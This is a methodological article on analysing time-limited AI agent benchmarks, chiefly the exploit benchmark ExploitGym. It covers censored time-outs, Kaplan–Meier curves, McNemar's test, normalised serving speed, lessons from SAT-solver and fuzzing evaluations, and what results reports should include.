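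How agents are told about the time limit also matters. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) studied agents that had to reach a deal before time ran out. They closed the fewest deals when they were told the limit only at the start, more when every turn showed the seconds left, and the most when every turn simply told them to hurry. Negotiation is very different from exploitation, but two laboratories that both "state the limit" could be giving their agents quite different instructions.

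To compare models on normalised time, an evaluator would have to control both what agents are told about their time and the clock. One way is to show every agent the normalised time remaining at each turn, in the same words, and to explain that the attempt ends when this figure reaches zero, whatever the container's clock shows. Changing the container's clock instead would be riskier, because some kernel exploits depend on precise timing. The evaluator also needs to treat all agents that stop early the same way, since asking an agent to continue can raise its score as much as a longer limit does. Running a sample of tasks with the same enforced limit but two different stated limits would show whether an agent's pacing affects how many tasks it solves.

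## How should results under a time limit be analysed and reported?

An agent that gives up and an agent that runs out of time both score zero, but only the second result is what statisticians call censored. If the limit cuts off an attempt after two hours, the evaluator knows only that a solve would have taken longer, if it came at all. An agent that gives up after 14 minutes has finished, and waiting longer would not have changed its result.

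For agents in general, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) defines *T* as the number of interactions an agent needs to complete a task and *C* as the number after which the evaluator stops it. The evaluator records the smaller of the two, so when *T* is larger than *C*, the true value of *T* remains unknown.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) applies the same distinction to robots that move objects between bins. A time-out counts as censored, because the robot was still working when the clock stopped. An object lost outside the workspace counts as a finished failure with an infinite success time. In an exploitation task, surrenders, refusals and flags that the judge rejects should also count as finished failures.

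A run that reaches the time limit can still succeed. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, stopped each agent after 20 minutes and tested whatever repair it had written by then. Of the 81 runs that hit the limit, 22 passed. This matters less for exploitation, where the agent normally has to submit a flag, but an evaluator should still check whether a stopped agent had already captured one.

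### Five tasks, two models

In this invented example, two models each try five tasks under a two-hour limit.

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved at 20 min | Solved at 20 min |
| 2 | Solved at 40 min | Solved at 40 min |
| 3 | Cut off at 120 min | Solved at 90 min |
| 4 | Cut off at 120 min | Solved at 110 min |
| 5 | Cut off at 120 min | Gave up at 30 min |

B did everything that A did, just as fast, and solved two more tasks. Two common ways of summarising the results hide this.

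| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share solved within two hours | 40% | 80% |
| Share solved, leaving out time-outs | 100% | 80% |
| Mean time on solved tasks | 30 min | 65 min |
| Possible solves if the same attempts had run longer | 2 to 5 | 4 |

Leaving out time-outs puts A ahead because it removes the tasks that were hard for A. Averaging the time over solved tasks makes B look half as fast as A, because B's average includes two hard tasks that A never finished. The reason for stopping also matters (last row), because with more time A might have overtaken B, whereas B could not have solved more than four tasks.

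Excluding time-outs or comparing average solve times across different sets of tasks would distort ExploitGym's results. Without the time-outs, GPT-5.5's score would rise from 13.4% to about 21% and Mythos Preview's from 17.5% to about 23%, halving the gap between them. Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 18 minutes on the tasks it solved, compared with 55 for Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 solved only 15 tasks. A fair comparison of speed would use only the tasks that both models solved.

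Time-outs also tend to be more common on harder tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a general benchmark with a five-hour limit, reports that 6.4% of runs in its hardest tier reached the limit, compared with about 3% in the other two tiers. Discarding these runs would make the benchmark easier.

### When the plain count is enough

If every attempt had the same two hours, the share of tasks solved within two hours needs no correction. The evaluator also knows whether each attempt had succeeded by any earlier time, so plotting the share of all attempts that had succeeded by each time gives a sound time-success curve, without guessing what the interrupted agents would have done next.

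A correction becomes necessary when attempts have different limits, for example because a server fault ended some of them early. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Arkhangelskiy also uses. It multiplies the chances of getting past each moment at which a solve occurred:

share still unsolved = product of (1 − solves at that moment / attempts still being observed)

If every attempt has the same time limit and surrenders are counted as attempts that never succeed, this method gives the same answer as the plain share. The result is badly wrong if the evaluator treats a surrender as censored. For model B, the share still unsolved would fall to 80% at 20 minutes. Task 5 would then drop out of the calculation at 30 minutes, and the share would fall to 53% at 40 minutes, 27% at 90 and zero at 110. B would appear to solve every task within two hours, including task 5, which it gave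 up on.

The method also assumes that the timing of the cut-off is unrelated to how likely the agent was to succeed. This is usually true of a random server fault but may not be true of rescaled running times. OpenAI enforced its limit in real time and converted the durations afterwards, so on the normalised scale the cut-off came earlier for attempts that spent more time in tools. Those attempts may have been harder or easier than average. If the test service was always faster than the public one, the curve is still reliable up to two normalised hours, but less reliable beyond that.

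### A paired comparison from ExploitGym

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 tried the same 898 tasks, so an evaluator can compare them task by task. This is more precise than comparing two percentages, because a task that both models solve, or both fail, gives no evidence about which is better.

| | GPT-5.5 solved | GPT-5.5 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview solved | 91 | 66 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview failed | 29 | 712 | 741 |
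| Total | 120 | 778 | 898 |

The overlap of 91 includes tasks that weaker models also solved, so Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not. Wang and colleagues also give smaller figures, 56 and 26, which leave out the 10 and 3 of these tasks that a weaker model solved too. The weaker models solved 57 of the tasks that at least one of the two leaders solved. Only 13 of those are outside the overlap, so the other 44 must be among the 91.

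McNemar's test uses only the 95 tasks on which one model succeeded and the other failed. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these tasks.

test statistic = (66 − 29)² / (66 + 29) = 14.4

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 7,000 comparisons. The size of the gap and its uncertainty follow from the same numbers:

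gap = (66 − 29) / 898 = 4.1 percentage points

standard error = √(95 − 37² / 898) / 898 = 1.08 percentage points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 2.0 to 6.2 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would widen it to 0.8–7.5 points.

The interval shows how much the gap might have differed if the benchmark's designers had picked 898 other flaws of the same kind. It may be a little too narrow, because the 520 userspace tasks come from only 161 projects, and a model that can exploit one flaw in a program may be more likely to exploit another in the same program.

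The interval covers only part of the variation between repeated runs. It reflects some luck on individual tasks, since that luck helps to produce the 95 disagreements, but it can't reflect anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as slow servers or a new version of the harness. Mythos Preview had only 127 solves at the two-hour mark of its six-hour run. With that count, its lead over GPT-5.5 would be seven tasks, and if the models still disagreed on about 95, the test statistic would be 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference.

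Repeating the whole benchmark would show how much the results vary between runs. Wiedmann and colleagues repeated their configurations up to five times on each of four scientific tasks, and 19.3% of runs ran out of budget before producing a score. On every task, many configurations finished in some runs but not in others, so the configurations that time out differ from run to run.

### Scores from solver competitions

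Computer scientists have compared programs under time limits for decades. Competitions for SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true, often use a score called the penalised average runtime. A solved problem counts as the time it took, and an unsolved one counts as a multiple of the limit, usually twice. Lower scores are better, and in the five-task example A would score 156 minutes and B 100. This score avoids both mistakes above because it keeps the failures in the average.

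This penalised score works less well when most attempts fail. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview would score about 208 minutes and GPT-5.5 about 215, while a model that solved nothing would score 240. Mythos Preview solved 31% more tasks than GPT-5.5, but their scores differ by only 3% because penalties for failures make up over 95% of each total. Tasks with no solution add the same penalty to every model, which shrinks the relative difference further. The penalty's factor of two is also arbitrary, and a model that gives up gets the same penalty as one that runs out of time.

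Solver researchers also plot the number of problems solved against time. This is the same as the time-success curve, so it applies directly to exploitation tasks. It doesn't replace the paired comparison, because two models can solve the same number of tasks by a given time without solving the same tasks.

No single number can replace the curve when two curves cross. Arkhangelskiy found that, on the same data, one robot control program ranked third by average time, with failures counted at the full limit, and first by how often it beat a human's time. A test of the whole curves also separated some pairs of programs with 25 to 30 attempts per object, while a test of success rates would need an estimated 600 to 1,500 to detect a five-point difference. The reduction in attempts depends on the shape of the robots' curves, and nobody has measured it for exploitation.

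### Calibrating one machine against another

SAT competitions usually run every solver on the same computers. DIMACS, a centre for discrete mathematics and computer science based at Rutgers University, had to do without that in its challenge on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Participants ran their programs on their own machines, so the organisers gave everyone a simple benchmark program to run as well. DIMACS's *Results Page* converts each running time to seconds on a reference machine, a 500 MHz Alpha:

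normalised time = measured time × (benchmark program's time on the Alpha / its time on the participant's machine)

The organisers then tested the conversion by running programs on both machines. DIMACS's *Ratios of Predicted Time on 500 Mhz Alpha to Actual Time* reports that the prediction was usually within 50% of the true time and occasionally wrong by slightly more than a factor of two. The error also changed with problem size. For the Lin–Kernighan algorithm, the conversion overestimated the time by 24–53% on a group of 1,000-city problems and underestimated it by 36% on a million-city problem. The organisers concluded that a twofold difference in normalised time may mean nothing.

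That caution also applies to normalised ExploitGym results. Published speeds for GLM-5.3 range from 70 to 115 tokens per second, a factor of 1.6, and nobody has published a check of rescaled times against real attempts on the public service. An evaluator could run such a check on a few dozen tasks. An easier precaution is to read the number of tasks each model solved from its curve at half and at double the assumed speed, and see whether the ranking holds.

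This calibration works poorly for served models, because their speed depends on how many other customers are using them and on which service the evaluator pays for. An old workstation runs the benchmark program at much the same speed every time, so it needs measuring only once. An evaluator could replay a fixed set of recorded exploitation sessions through the test service and the public service during the same hours, but the resulting ratio would hold only for that price tier and that period.

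The other solution people tried was to count steps instead of seconds. In slides from 2008 published by the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, David Johnson shows the same Lin–Kernighan program taking about an hour on a 1984 computer and 0.57 seconds on one from 2008. The number of basic operations would hardly have changed. But Johnson warns that these counts may not track running time in complicated algorithms or help compare algorithms that work in different ways. Token and turn budgets have the same strengths and problems.

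### What fuzzing researchers learned

Fuzzers are the closest comparison to exploitation agents because both search for flaws at random and under a time limit. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers that proposed better fuzzers and found a problem in every evaluation. In 17 of the papers, the researchers didn't report how many trials they had run.

Klees and colleagues ran a fuzzer called AFL and an improved version, AFLFast, 30 times each on several programs. On one program, a typical AFLFast run had found 4 crashing inputs after six hours, and a typical AFL run had found none. After 24 hours, AFLFast had found 8 and AFL had found 14. Both differences were statistically significant, so a paper with a six-hour limit would have reported a significant advantage for AFLFast that reversed by 24 hours.

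They recommend many trials (they used 30), a statistical test, runs of at least 24 hours and plots of performance over time. Later work supports the concern about duration. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that rankings changed between one hour and 24 hours, and advises runs of at least eight hours. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) found that the time needed depends on the target. For the text-rendering library HarfBuzz, even 47 hours was too short by the paper's criterion. Five trials, however, led to much the same conclusions as twenty.

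The plots, tests and repeated trials also work for exploitation agents, but the recommended number of trials is too expensive. Thirty passes through ExploitGym with GPT-5.5 would cost about $930,000. Three to five passes, or repeats of a random subset of tasks, are more realistic.

Klees and colleagues also point out that a long run contains the results of every shorter one. This is true for a fuzzer, which behaves the same way whatever the time limit, but not for an agent that adjusts its pace to the limit. Each fuzzing trial also had its own processor, which no customer of a shared model service can arrange.

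### What official bodies ask for

AISI has gone furthest on budgets. In their paper for the institute, McFadyen and colleagues make three recommendations:

- report results over a range of budgets, so that readers can tell a score that has levelled off from one that the budget held down
- document and justify the rules for resubmission, feedback and how the budget is split between attempts
- compare generations of models at matched budgets within a wide shared range

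AISI says it now reports how reliably models solve tasks, and how hard a task they can solve, at several budgets. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. These recommendations are for budgets measured in tokens. They also apply to budgets measured in hours, but they don't address serving speed.

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's practices are voluntary and one of its three main sections covers analysis and reporting. A companion publication, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. NIST's *New Report* explains that common benchmark analyses may rest on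 unstated assumptions, mix up different meanings of performance or misjudge uncertainty. An exploitation score is open to all three criticisms if its publisher doesn't say whether it describes these 898 flaws or flaws in general.

Ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, belong to a network of government bodies that test AI. Its guide for outside evaluators, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), asks them to record the following:

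- the reasoning effort
- the provider and any known details of how it serves the model
- the number of trials
- the version of the evaluation
- whether safeguards were on
- the uncertainty of the results

The guide does not cover tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Its lists of settings include neither a time limit nor a serving speed. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. A time-limited score is hard to reproduce if the time limit or serving speed is unknown.

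### What a report should contain

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) asks researchers to state the exact quantity that a score estimates, the stopping rule and the method for calculating uncertainty. The table below applies this to exploitation under a time limit, and its last column compares each item with Z.ai's footnote on ExploitGym.

| Item | Why readers need it | In *GLM-5.3* |
|---|---|---|
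| Outcome and time for every task | Gives the whole time-success curve and the overlap for a paired test | Missing; two counts per model |
| The limit and how the evaluator enforced it | Real and normalised limits allow different amounts of work, and agents may pace themselves | Two and six hours of rescaled time; nothing on what agents knew |
| Serving speed, service and date | Speed sets the token allowance and changes within weeks | Three speeds and their source; no date or service |
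| Tokens read and written | Lets readers apply another speed or price | Missing |
| Tool time | This part doesn't shrink when the model runs faster | Included in the limit, but no figures |
| Attempts per task | Shows how much luck may affect the count | One |
| Reasons for stopping | Separates censored attempts from finished failures | Missing |
| Task-set version | Removed tasks change counts and percentages | 869 tasks |
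| Harness and settings | The same model can hit the limit far more often in another harness | Claude Code 2.1.207, highest reasoning effort, sampling settings |

*ClawBench* (2026) shows why the reasons runs stopped should be reported. It tested agents on 153 everyday online tasks with a 30-minute limit. GLM-5 ran out of time in 48% of its runs, while GPT-5.4 did so in 4% and typically took about three minutes when it failed. Success rates alone would not reveal that a longer limit might help GLM-5 but would do little for GPT-5.4.

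The harness can have a similar effect. In *Harness or Model?*, one set-up with a company's own harness reached the 20-minute limit once. Its counterpart with a neutral harness reached it in 32 of 160 attempts and issued about twice as many tool calls per session.

Token counts let readers convert between time limits and token limits. To compare their token budgets with a benchmark that usually has a limit of 3.3 hours, McFadyen and colleagues looked up how many tokens their own agents had used by that time, which was about 7.3 million.

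Z.ai's footnote is more informative than most because it gives the exact harness version, the number of tasks and the speeds. Another laboratory could use these to repeat most of the test for the three models named in the footnote. Z.ai ran each ExploitGym task once, although it ran Terminal-Bench 3.0 three times.

The lack of results for individual tasks causes the clearest problem. GLM-5.3 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 105 solves to 80 at two hours and by 130 to 120 at six. McNemar's test depends on how many tasks both models solved, and without that number the statistic for the two-hour lead could be anywhere from 3.4 to 25. If the models were equally capable, the statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance one time in twenty. At two hours it exceeds 3.84 if the models share at least 12 solves, which is very likely, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 shared 91. At six hours it does so only if GLM-5.3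 also solved at least 112 of Opus 4.8's 120 tasks, or 93%. GPT-5.5 shared 76% of its solves with Mythos Preview. At that rate the six-hour statistic would be about 1.5, too small to show a difference between the two models. A list of the tasks each model solved would let readers calculate the statistic exactly.
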